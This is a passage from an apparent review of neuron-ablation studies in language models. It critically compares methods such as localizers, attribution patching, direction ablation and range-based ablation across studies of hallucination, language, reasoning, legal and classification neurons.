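Nobody has measured self-repair for Gemma's H-neurons, so we don't know how much it contributes to the small effect. One could test for it by repeating Gong and colleagues' procedure, removing the H-neurons and checking which other units become more important.

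### A signal that the model does not read

The H-neurons might also have little influence because the model doesn't use what they encode when it chooses its answer. The contribution score can't rule this out, because it measures the size of what a neuron adds to its layer's output but not the direction. A neuron can therefore score highly even if it writes in a direction that later layers don't use.

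The timing also raises doubt about whether the neurons cause hallucinations. The probe reads them as the model processes each word of the answer, after the model has chosen that word. A neuron that reacts to an unlikely name could therefore detect the hallucination accurately without helping to cause it. It might still influence later words, but TriviaQA answers are usually short. Reading the neurons on the last word of the question, before the answer starts, would better test whether they are involved in choosing the answer.

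### Removing a direction

When many neurons share a signal, an experimenter can remove the direction they all write to, as Elazar and colleagues did with grammatical properties in BERT. If u is a vector of length 1 that points in this direction, each output vector h becomes

h − (h · u)u

This deletes the component along u, whichever neurons produced it.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared disabling a unit with removing its direction from the layer's output in a language model with 125 million parameters. One unit in the first layer distinguishes frequent function words, such as "the", from content words, such as names. Disabling it changed the model's next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats. A loss increase of 0.001 nats lowers the probability of the right word by about 0.1%. Removing the function-word direction from the layer's output had 148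 times the effect of removing a random direction of the same length. For a unit that responds to sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

Oskin concludes that features in a redundant network must be tested by ablating directions, because ablating units systematically understates how much a feature matters. The result comes from a small model with specially designed logical units in its feed-forward layers, so the exact ratios may not carry over to Gemma. The ratios are large partly because a random direction carries very little. Removing a direction also deletes everything the layer writes along it, which may include information unrelated to the feature.

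The Gemma experiments changed only individual neurons. A further test would remove the direction that best separates hallucinated from correct answers, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. If the model's answers still hardly changed, this could no longer be because other neurons in the same layer carry the same signal. It would then be more likely that Gemma doesn't use the signal in that layer.

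## Removing language and reasoning neurons from large models

The ablation experiments on Gemma measured accuracy only on the kind of question used to find the neurons, so they couldn't show whether the neurons were specific to those questions. Neurons that matter for quiz questions might matter just as much for arithmetic. Two studies of decoder-only models look for units that serve one broad ability, such as language or reasoning, using a list of abilities from neuroscience. In the human brain, language, demanding reasoning and thinking about other people's beliefs rely on largely separate networks. People with damage confined to the language areas can keep most of their other abilities, including arithmetic.

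### Units that respond to sentences

Neuroscientists find a person's language network by identifying the brain regions that respond more when the person reads sentences than when they read lists of made-up words. This procedure is called a localizer. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 lists of twelve made-up words. For every unit they computed a t-value, the difference between its mean activations on the two sets divided by the standard error of that difference. They took the units with the highest t-values as the model's language units.

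AlKhamissi and colleagues studied 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters, ten of them in the language experiment. They defined a unit as one dimension of a layer's representation, so Llama 3.1 8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units, and the top 1% is 1,310. The language experiment used SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which test grammar, and GLUE, a broader collection that includes SST-2 and QNLI. As a control, they ablated the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, three times per model. The table averages their published accuracies over the ten models and three test sets.

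| Share of units ablated | Language units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

The smallest ablation removed 46 to 256 units, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy by 12 points. AlKhamissi and colleagues put its effect size at 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d), against 0.1 for random units. At 1% ablation, every model lost between 13 and 39 points. Removing random units lowered accuracy by less than 3 points in nine of the ten models and by 9 points in Gemma 2B. In four models, accuracy on BLiMP fell to between 49% and 54%, reaching the floor set by guessing (50%). Llama 3.1 8B was the most robust at first, losing under 2 points at 0.125%, but it lost 21 at 1%.

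These are some of the largest gaps between chosen and random units in any ablation study of language models. They show that the units matter, but not that they matter for language in particular. The contrast between sentences and gibberish selects units that respond to ordinary text, and almost every task a language model receives is written in it. With its language units ablated, Mistral 7B could no longer complete "The quick brown fox" and mostly repeated the word "fool". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model in this state can't understand its input, so it would fail at any task put to it in words. In humans, by contrast, damage to the language areas can leave reasoning intact.

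The random units also came from anywhere in the model, whereas the language units were clustered in certain layers. Part of the 26-point gap could reflect the importance of those layers, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

### Reasoning units and social units

AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried the localizers for two other brain networks on ten instruction-tuned models. The multiple demand network becomes more active as a problem gets harder, so they compared hard sums (with numbers from 100 to 200) with easy ones (numbers up to 20). The theory of mind network supports reasoning about what other people believe. Its localizer compares ten stories in which a character holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or text is out of date. The researchers tested the multiple demand units on MATH, a set of four-option mathematics problems, and the theory of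 mind units on ToMi, a set of stories in which someone moves an object while another character may be absent.

| Test | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (reasoning units) | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| ToMi (social units) | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |

Averaged over the published results for all ten models, ablating the social units did no more damage than ablating random units, and ablating the reasoning units did only slightly more. AlKhamissi and colleagues identify specialised reasoning units in three models and specialised social units in four. In Mistral 7B, for example, ablating the social units cut accuracy on false-belief questions from 79% to 64%, while ablating random units cut it to 70%. In Phi-3.5-mini, both ablations cut it from 51% to 18%.

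Some of the failures provide little evidence about specialisation. Guessing on MATH gives 25%, and Falcon 7B scored 24.8% before any ablation, so it showed no mathematical ability that ablation could reduce. Llama 2 13B, one of the three models with apparent reasoning units, started at only 29.4%.

The theory-of-mind localizer also uses very few stories for the number of units it ranks. If no unit in Llama 3.1 8B had any real preference between the two kinds of story, about 1% of them, or 1,310, would still have a one-sided p-value below 0.01 by chance, which is the same number the procedure selects. The procedure always selects the top 1%, whether or not the model has any units that specialise.

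A follow-up with larger models did not support the method either. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing 15 random draws of units and the 1% of units with the lowest activation. The top units did not do significantly more harm than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, the units with the lowest activation did significantly more harm than the top ones. One possible reason is that layer outputs can be negative, so the lowest activations may include strongly negative ones, which change a lot when set to zero.

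Jamaa and colleagues also disabled the arithmetic units and measured theory of mind. This lowered performance on all three social benchmarks more than disabling the theory-of-mind units did, the opposite of what we would expect if those units were specific to theory of mind.

More stimuli may help. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had GPT-5 write 100 new stimuli for each condition, based on materials from earlier brain-imaging studies. They report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units, and what they call suggestive evidence that models use the same units to interpret indirect or figurative language. Even with good stimuli, a localizer, like predictivity, selects units by how they respond, and a unit can respond to a contrast without affecting the answer.

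### Attribution patching

Han and colleagues instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. For each task, they built pairs of nearly identical problems with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Measuring a neuron's effect directly would mean running the model on the first phrase, replacing the neuron's activation with its activation from the second, and seeing how far the preference for "are" falls. This takes one run per neuron for each pair, or 1.77 million runs in a model with that many neurons.

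Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. The score of neuron i is

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

where zᵢ is the neuron's activation and L is the difference between the scores that the model gives to the two possible answers. The derivative ∂L/∂zᵢ, or gradient, is the rate at which L changes as the activation changes. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every neuron. The numbers below are invented to show how the score works.

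| Neuron | Activation on "keys" | Activation on "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Neurons A and B both distinguish plural from singular subjects perfectly, so both would have a predictivity of 100%. But B's score is zero because the choice of verb doesn't depend on it. Neuron C strongly affects the verb but has the same activation in both sentences, so it can't be the reason the model chooses "are" in one and "is" in the other. Only A both distinguishes the subjects and affects the verb. Its score of 1.0 means that giving it the activation from the singular sentence should reduce the preference for "are" by about 1.0.

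The estimate assumes the effect is linear, although the gradient describes only small changes. If the effect of changing A levelled off halfway, the true reduction would be 0.5. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with measured effects for the connections between a model's parts. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were on average about twice as large. Han and colleagues therefore used the scores to pick candidates, which they then tested by ablation.

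### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and 9 on social reasoning, such as how a person feels after losing a competition. The six models were Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 in two sizes, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they summed each neuron's scores over all the problem pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 to 2,523 per model.

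The sets of neurons selected for two tasks had an average overlap (Jaccard similarity) of 12.9% when the tasks came from the same domain and 3.0% when they came from different domains. Sets of equal size with these overlaps share about 23% and 6% of their neurons, while sets drawn at random would share 0.1%.

In the ablation experiment, they selected neurons using one task and measured the drop in accuracy on another. They ran the model on the second task's original problem, but replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from the problem's alternative version. Across all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different ones. The table gives the results by domain, in percentage points.

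| Domain | Own neurons, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, this domain's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average same-domain loss of 25.9 points is weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average of 19.1 points. The effect is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating its neurons lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9 points, and the difference from the cross-domain losses was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146). In each of the six models, the same-domain loss was at least six times the cross-domain loss.

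Like the cross-task curves in RoBERTa, the comparison between domains is a stronger control than random neurons, because neurons selected for other domains also have high attribution scores. But the ablation method weakens this control, because it replaces a neuron's activation on one version of a prompt with its activation on the other. Suppose a neuron is selected because it distinguishes "key" from "keys", and the second task is to compute 132 − 129, with 130 − 129 as the alternative version. If the neuron responds to grammatical number, its activation is much the same in both sums, so the replacement changes almost nothing. The small cross-domain loss then shows only that the neuron doesn't carry the difference between the two sums, and arithmetic may still depend on it.

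Zero and mean ablation avoid this problem because they overwrite the neuron whatever the task. When Han and colleagues tried both in Qwen2.5-32B, each method lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 0.7 points on tasks from other domains and by 2.5 to 13 times as much on tasks from the same domain. This is more direct evidence than the main experiment that the neurons are domain-specific. But the same-domain losses are much smaller than in the main experiment, so Qwen can do most of its reasoning without the highest-scoring neurons.

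Ablating the language neurons of Han and colleagues barely affects other domains, whereas ablating the language units of AlKhamissi and colleagues seems to affect everything. The two sets probably have different functions. A unit that responds to any normal sentence helps the model read the question. The neurons of Han and colleagues distinguish pairs such as "this" and "these" at the last token before the answer, and a model can lose them and still understand what it reads. Their ablation is also gentler, because it affects a tenth as large a share of units and changes feed-forward neurons rather than representation dimensions.

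A longer example from Qwen2.5-32B illustrates the separation. Asked how heat changes a rubber band, the model gave correct physics with grammatical errors when it lacked its language neurons, and wrong physics in grammatical sentences when it lacked its physical reasoning neurons. The researchers zeroed 5% of all neurons each time to make the effect visible in a single text, and they show such answers for only this one question.

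### Whether the tasks only look alike

Tasks in the same domain share a topic as well as a kind of reasoning. Social problems mention people and feelings, and physical ones mention objects and materials. A model that sorted its inputs by topic might use the same neurons for two social tasks without having any mechanism specific to social reasoning. Han and colleagues address this possibility in two ways.

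Their first control measures how similar the prompts are, using word counts, two kinds of text embedding (vectors that represent the meaning of words or sentences) and the vectors that Qwen assigns to words before any processing. They grouped the 46 tasks by each measure and compared the groups with the four domains. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. Sentence embeddings, the best text measure, scored 0.39, and Qwen's word vectors scored 0.04.

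They also fitted a regression that predicts two tasks' neuron overlap from the similarity of their prompts and whether the tasks share a domain. Sharing a domain still raised the overlap with every measure of prompt similarity, by 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three of them but by only 0.14 with sentence embeddings. Topic and vocabulary therefore can't account for all of the modular pattern, though sentence meaning seems to account for a good part of it.

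The other control is GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. If the pattern came from the words in the prompts, GPT-2 should show it too. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. When the researchers left out the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6. They conclude that the organisation depends on the model being able to solve the tasks.

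GPT-2 is a weak stand-in for a large model that only recognises topics, because it is also much worse at representing what a text is about. The comparison measures only overlap and includes no ablations. The paper describes GPT-2's effect as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but the reported effect sizes are 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the others, roughly a twofold difference.

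Neither control fully accounts for prompt format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, with two worked examples followed by a third case to complete, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. Attribution patching reads the neurons at the last token of the prompt, where a shared format could matter most. The physical tasks have the highest overlap with other domains (4.7%), and shared templates may contribute to this. However, Han and colleagues report that arithmetic written in digits and in words draws on the same neurons, which format alone would not produce.

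Some tasks are also nearly identical. Three of the eight language tasks test whether "this" or "these" agrees with a noun, so a neuron selected with one will naturally matter for the others. The domain averages don't separate such pairs from less similar ones, such as arithmetic and code.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) makes a single language system less certain. It compared five tasks on the forms and rules of language with five on its use. The researchers looked for each task's circuit, the parts of the model responsible for the behaviour. Circuits for the formal tasks didn't overlap especially strongly with each other, which is evidence against one region for all of language. They were better at performing each other's tasks, though, so they had something in common. Han and colleagues' language tasks may look more unified because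 six of the eight come from the same benchmark, BLiMP.

### Whole components and single neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, from May 2026, tests specificity with a similar design on five smaller models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Its six tasks are addition, Boolean logic, choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, finding the colour of an object in a passage, and two sets of school science questions. The study uses both whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and single feed-forward neurons as units.

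For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers kept the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consists of the units that appeared in at least half of the examples. They then zeroed one circuit at a time and computed a specificity gap for each task A:

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks B

Δ(A, B) is the accuracy lost on task A after removing the circuit for task B. If accuracy on addition falls 80 points when the addition circuit is removed, and 20 points on average when another task's circuit is removed, the gap is 60 points. The paper also measures reuse, the average share of one example's top units that belong to the task's circuit. It uses two attribution methods throughout. One averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, which reduces the error of the linear estimate, and the other changes how the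 backward pass computes the gradient.

| Units | Attribution method | Reuse (median) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Averaged gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components | Modified backward pass | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Averaged gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Modified backward pass | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Removing the components for one task harms the other tasks almost as much as it harms that one. Most components in these circuits serve every task, and in Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 that all six circuits share are feed-forward blocks. Neurons are far more specific, and with mean ablation the gaps grow to 36.1 and 30.7 points. These results agree with Han and colleagues' central claim, using ablations that delete the neurons' signals instead of replacing them with misleading ones. They also fit Han and colleagues' finding that the neurons for all four domains lie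 mostly in the same middle and late layers, since disabling a whole feed-forward block will then affect several domains at once.

On average, only about 4% of the neurons that matter most for one example belong to the set that recurs across examples, which is a problem for any claim about "the neurons for a task". Han and colleagues add up scores over examples, so a neuron can enter their top 0.1% by mattering a lot for a few problems. They don't report how many of their neurons recur across problems. Their ablations show that the set they select still transfers to other tasks, which would be hard to explain if the set were mostly noise.

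A set of components chosen for a whole task can miss those that matter for individual sentences. In the name-choosing task, zeroing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The researchers then repeated the test in Gemma 2 2B with features extracted by a second network. Removing the features common to at least half of the sentences left accuracy at 100%, but removing each sentence's own top features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

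Two further results limit the agreement. The neuron circuits that the two attribution methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.16, so the choice of method strongly affects which neurons count as important. Han and colleagues used only one method. In the smaller models, neuron circuits for different tasks also barely overlapped, except for the two sets of science questions. Even the circuits for addition and Boolean logic, which would both count as formal reasoning, shared almost nothing. This is a weak counterexample, though, because four of the five models scored only 57% to 72% on Boolean logic, where guessing gives 50%.

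### Tasks that the model can't do

Ablating neurons can lower a model's accuracy on a task only if the model has some ability at that task. *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-2-XL could do three tasks from psychology experiments. In the implicit causality task, people tend to continue "Gary scared Anna because" with "he" and "Gary feared Anna because" with "she". In the sound-gender task, they treat invented names ending in a vowel as female more often than names ending in a consonant. In the sound-shape task, they match invented words like "maluma" to round shapes and "takete" to spiky ones.

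The researchers split each task's material in half. They used one half to select neurons, multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient to estimate the effect of setting it to zero. On the other half, they zeroed or doubled the top 5 or top 50 neurons and measured how much higher the model scored the expected answer than the alternative. A difference of 0.60 means the model favours the expected answer by about 1.8 to 1, and zero means no preference.

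| Task | Intact | Top 5 zeroed | Top 50 zeroed | Random 50 zeroed | Top 50 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit causality | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 3.47 |
| Sound and gender | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 1.13 |
| Sound and shape | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.38 |

GPT-2-XL does well on implicit causality, where 50 neurons account for nearly all of its preference and 50 random neurons account for almost none. On the sound-shape task, the model had no significant preference before ablation, and ablation made no clear difference. Duan and colleagues conclude that a model has specialised neurons for the abilities it has, but not for those it lacks.

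The flat result for sound and shape was partly unavoidable because the preference was already close to zero and could not fall much further. The doubling experiment is more informative because it could have revealed a weak ability. If some of the selected neurons had carried real information about shape, amplifying them should have helped on the new words, but the answers got slightly worse. The ranking had probably picked up chance patterns in the 20 word pairs.

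The sound-gender result is also less secure than it appears in the table, because with only 16 pairs of names, the intact model's preference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The evidence that ablation removes a real ability therefore comes mainly from implicit causality. That evidence is strong, but it concerns the size of a preference between two words, which can disappear without a large change in the model's accuracy on other questions.

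## Removing too many or shared neurons in legal reasoning and text classification

Fifty neurons are a tiny part of GPT-2-XL, but studies of newer models often zero thousands of units at once. Removing that many can break the model and make accuracy collapse, regardless of what the units encode. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, searched seven open models with roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters for neurons specific to law. Whether they found any depended heavily on the share of neurons they removed.

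### From 0.3% to 1% of the neurons

Three of their seven tasks are multiple-choice law questions: LexEval on Chinese law, part of LexGLUE on US cases, and LEXam from Swiss university exams. The others are MedQA (medical questions), PIQA (which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task works), GSM8K (school maths problems) and WMT19 (translation). They scored each neuron much as Duan and colleagues did, multiplying its activation by its gradient, here the gradient of the correct answer's probability. They averaged the scores over training examples, zeroed the highest-scoring 0.3%, 0.5% or 1% of neurons, and tested the model on other examples. They counted attention units as well as feed-forward neurons, so 0.5% of Llama 3.1 8B is 5,570 units.

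The table covers four of the tasks. Each cell gives the score in percent for the intact model, then with the top 0.5% of neurons zeroed, then with a random 0.5% zeroed.

| Model | LEXam | PIQA | GSM8K | WMT19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2 / 1.4 / 43.6 | 78.8 / 0.0 / 72.6 | 80.1 / 0.8 / 74.9 | 88.4 / 0.0 / 86.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0 / 4.6 / 31.6 | 87.5 / 0.8 / 84.1 | 86.4 / 0.2 / 84.7 | 90.2 / 0.0 / 89.3 |
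| Gemma 3 12B | 39.8 / 1.2 / 7.4 | 82.4 / 1.4 / 82.2 | 85.9 / 0.1 / 77.2 | 80.7 / 0.0 / 75.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.2 / 1.4 / 14.8 | 0.8 / 0.0 / 0.2 | 79.1 / 1.1 / 75.0 | 43.8 / 0.1 / 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.8 / 0.0 / 13.0 | 11.2 / 23.1 / 38.9 | 62.1 / 0.2 / 75.3 | 43.3 / 12.7 / 41.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 18.2 / 0.0 / 18.2 | 73.3 / 2.3 / 74.4 | 52.8 / 1.2 / 33.0 | 38.4 / 0.3 / 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0 / 0.0 / 9.8 | 83.0 / 0.0 / 80.0 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 25.0 | 74.2 / 0.0 / 71.9 |

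Zeroing the chosen neurons lowered the score to below 5% in 45 of the 49 model-task combinations. Loss of knowledge alone can't explain drops this large. Guessing between PIQA's two options would still score about 50%, so a model at 0.0% has probably stopped giving usable answers, as Llama did on MMLU after random ablation.

Zeroing random neurons changed the score by more than 10 points in 20 of the 49 combinations, and raised it in 13 of those, although the paper describes this control as almost identical to the baseline. Some of the intact models probably had trouble with the answer format (Gemma 4 scores 0.8% on PIQA), and zeroing random neurons may change that by chance. Qwen3-14B gives the clearest comparison, because random zeroing changed none of its seven scores by more than 8 points.

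To test specificity, Onami and colleagues zeroed the neurons chosen for one task and measured performance on all the others. With 1% of neurons zeroed, performance fell to nearly zero on every task. They suggest that a set this large includes many neurons that matter for all tasks. With 0.3%, they list seven cases in which only the target task suffered: LEXam and PIQA in Qwen3-8B, PIQA in Qwen3-14B, GSM8K and WMT19 in GPT-OSS-20B, and WMT19 in both Gemma 4 and Olmo 3. They focus on 0.5% because task-specific neurons showed up most clearly there. Because they chose this threshold based on the results, the 0.5% results somewhat overstate how task-specific the neurons are.

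All three thresholds may also be too high. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the target task drops sharply between ablating the top 100 and the top 1,000 neurons, and 0.3% of that model's neurons is already about 3,300. It would be more informative to test the other tasks at the point where accuracy on the target task starts to fall, but the cross-task comparisons cover only the three larger sets. Han and colleagues, who found domain-specific neurons at 0.1%, worked closer to that point, though with a different ablation method.

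### Neurons that every task shares

At 0.5%, the damage to other tasks varied greatly between models. Shared neurons are those in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks.

| Model | Neurons in the top 0.5% | Shared | Other tasks after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | nearly all close to zero |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | nearly all close to zero |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | mostly spared |
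| Gemma 4 E4B | 4,945 | 359 | mostly spared |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | mostly spared |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | spared only by GSM8K and LexGLUE neurons |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | spared only by GSM8K neurons |

When Onami and colleagues left the shared neurons out of each set, ablation lowered accuracy mainly on the target task in all seven models. In Qwen3-8B, excluding 316 of 5,529 neurons was enough to confine most of the accuracy loss to the target task, where previously accuracy had collapsed across tasks. The smaller size of the ablation doesn't explain this, because Llama's sets still held about 3,500 neurons after the exclusion. That is slightly more than its top 0.3%, and Llama is not among the models with task-specific results at 0.3%.

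However, the number of shared neurons doesn't predict the damage well. Gemma 3 has 1,310 shared neurons, four times as many as Qwen3-8B, yet zeroing all of them barely reduced its accuracy on the other tasks. These neurons were among the highest-scoring for each of those tasks, so a high score doesn't establish that a task depends on the neuron. In the Qwen models, the collapse may come from a few particular shared neurons.

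The evidence for law-specific neurons is weaker than the evidence for task-specific neurons in general. The neurons chosen for the three legal tasks overlap more than most, and in three models, ablating one legal task's neurons tended weakly to harm performance on the other two. But in four models, the legal neurons also overlap substantially with those for MedQA and PIQA. All five tasks are multiple choice, while GSM8K and WMT19 require longer text, so some of the overlap may come from neurons involved in choosing an answer letter. This doesn't explain GPT-OSS-20B well, because its legal neurons overlap with those for GSM8K.

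### Three neurons that break a model

A general collapse can take far fewer neurons. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set whose removal breaks a model. They took one 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added strong random noise to its input vectors 100 times, and ranked every unit s by its average change in activation:

importance(s) = (1/100) Σᵢ |Aₛ(clean) − Aₛ(noisy run i)|

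They then zeroed units cumulatively, one at a time from the top of this list, until the model's perplexity on the passage had risen tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A value of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took 3 to 45 units. The table gives perplexity on a larger set of Wikipedia text.

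| Model | Units zeroed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity in the millions is worse than giving every token the same probability. The paper's abstract associates a rise of 20 orders of magnitude with the 72-billion-parameter model, but in its table that rise is for Gemma 7B. The abstract also lists over 1.1 billion neurons for the larger model. This can't be a count of feed-forward neurons, since even Mistral Large has only about 2.5 million. Most of the critical units are outputs of the matrix that writes a feed-forward block's result into the residual stream, and they are mainly in the first and last layers.

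Qin and colleagues tested three models of about 70 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics, coding and instruction following. All 21 scores fell to exactly zero. Llama 3.3 70B printed a string of slashes when asked for the capital of France.

Perplexity stays near normal as the first critical units are removed, then jumps once the whole set is gone. Scaling down their activations shows a similar threshold. In Llama 3.3 70B, halving the seven activations raised perplexity only from 5.54 to 6.09, while cutting them to 30% raised it to 2,194. Reversing their sign raised it to 25.8, compared with 3.85 million when they were zeroed. This suggests that later layers do not depend mainly on the direction of these signals. The activations may be so large that they affect the normalisation step, which rescales the whole vector according to its size. Reversing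 their sign would leave that size roughly the same. Qin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

For some models, the number of critical units also depends on the stopping rule. For Qwen2.5 32B, it is 45 if perplexity has to rise tenfold but more than 1,000 if it has to rise a hundredfold. For Gemma 7B, it is three whether the required rise is tenfold or twenty orders of magnitude.

### Controls for a steep curve

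In tests on one model, Qin and colleagues found the same three units with encyclopedia text, news and biographies, and in five languages. If a researcher ran their procedure on film reviews and called the resulting units sentiment neurons, ablating them would reduce accuracy on film reviews to its minimum, while ablating the same number of random units would do almost nothing. The curve would look like excellent evidence for sentiment neurons, even though the drop in accuracy had nothing to do with sentiment.

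A random baseline can't reveal the mistake because randomly chosen units rarely include the critical ones. If five units are critical, a random 0.5% of the model has only a 2.5% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.995⁵) and almost never contains all five. Averaging over more random draws makes the baseline more precise but doesn't solve this problem.

A second curve, for tasks that the ablation did not target, would reveal the mistake. The intact model should do well on these control tasks, which shouldn't all share the target's answer format. Experiments on text classification show that the controls should also include tasks closely related to the target.

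### Neurons that serve several classes

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied neurons associated with individual text classes, such as business or sports news. They treated each dimension of the penultimate layer's representation as a neuron and ranked these neurons by average absolute activation on the texts of a class. In GPT-2, the top 30% for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%, whereas two random sets of that size would overlap by about 30%. Some of this excess comes from the ranking itself, because a neuron with large activations on all text ranks high for every class.

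They observed that a neuron's activations on one class usually follow a roughly normal distribution, and that the average differs between classes. Their method, NeuronLens, therefore assigns a class a range of activations in place of the whole neuron:

range = [μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on training texts of that class. If these activations are normally distributed, the range covers 98.8% of them. The ablation sets the neuron to zero only if its activation falls inside the range, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

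How much this protects other classes depends on the distance between the class means. If two classes have the same spread and their means are d standard deviations apart, the share of the other class's activations inside the range is Φ(2.5 − d) − Φ(−2.5 − d).

| Distance between the means (in σ) | Other class's activations set to zero |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 93.3% |
| 2 | 69.1% |
| 3 | 30.9% |
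| 4 | 6.7% |

This kind of separation between classes is common in models fine-tuned on the task and much rarer in a frozen one. Haider and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on the classification tasks, but kept Llama 3.2 3B frozen and gave it a few worked examples in its prompt. On a set of short texts labelled by emotion, the activations of two classes overlapped by less than 25% in 56% of comparisons for BERT and 4% for Llama.

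The next table compares zeroing whole neurons with zeroing only the range. It gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first for the target class and then for the others. The experiments ablated 50% of the dimensions in BERT and GPT-2 and 30% in Llama.

| Model and task | Whole neuron: target | Whole neuron: others | Range only: target | Range only: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics | −27.1 | +1.2 | −26.1 | +1.3 |
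| BERT, emotions | −29.1 | +1.3 | −27.9 | +1.4 |
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −10.3 | −73.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −69.6 | −79.7 | −59.4 |
| Llama, DBpedia | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

The method reduces damage to other classes most in Llama on the full set of 14 DBpedia article categories. The reduction there is 25 points, and the method keeps almost all of the effect on the target. But Llama still loses 66 points on the other 13 categories, so the ablation is far from specific in the only frozen model.

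Ablating only a range of a neuron's activations does less damage to the other classes partly because it changes fewer activations on their texts. On a text from the target class, the range covers nearly every activation, so the ablation is almost as large as zeroing the whole neuron. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen activations on the other classes' texts would show how much of the improvement depends on the ranges.

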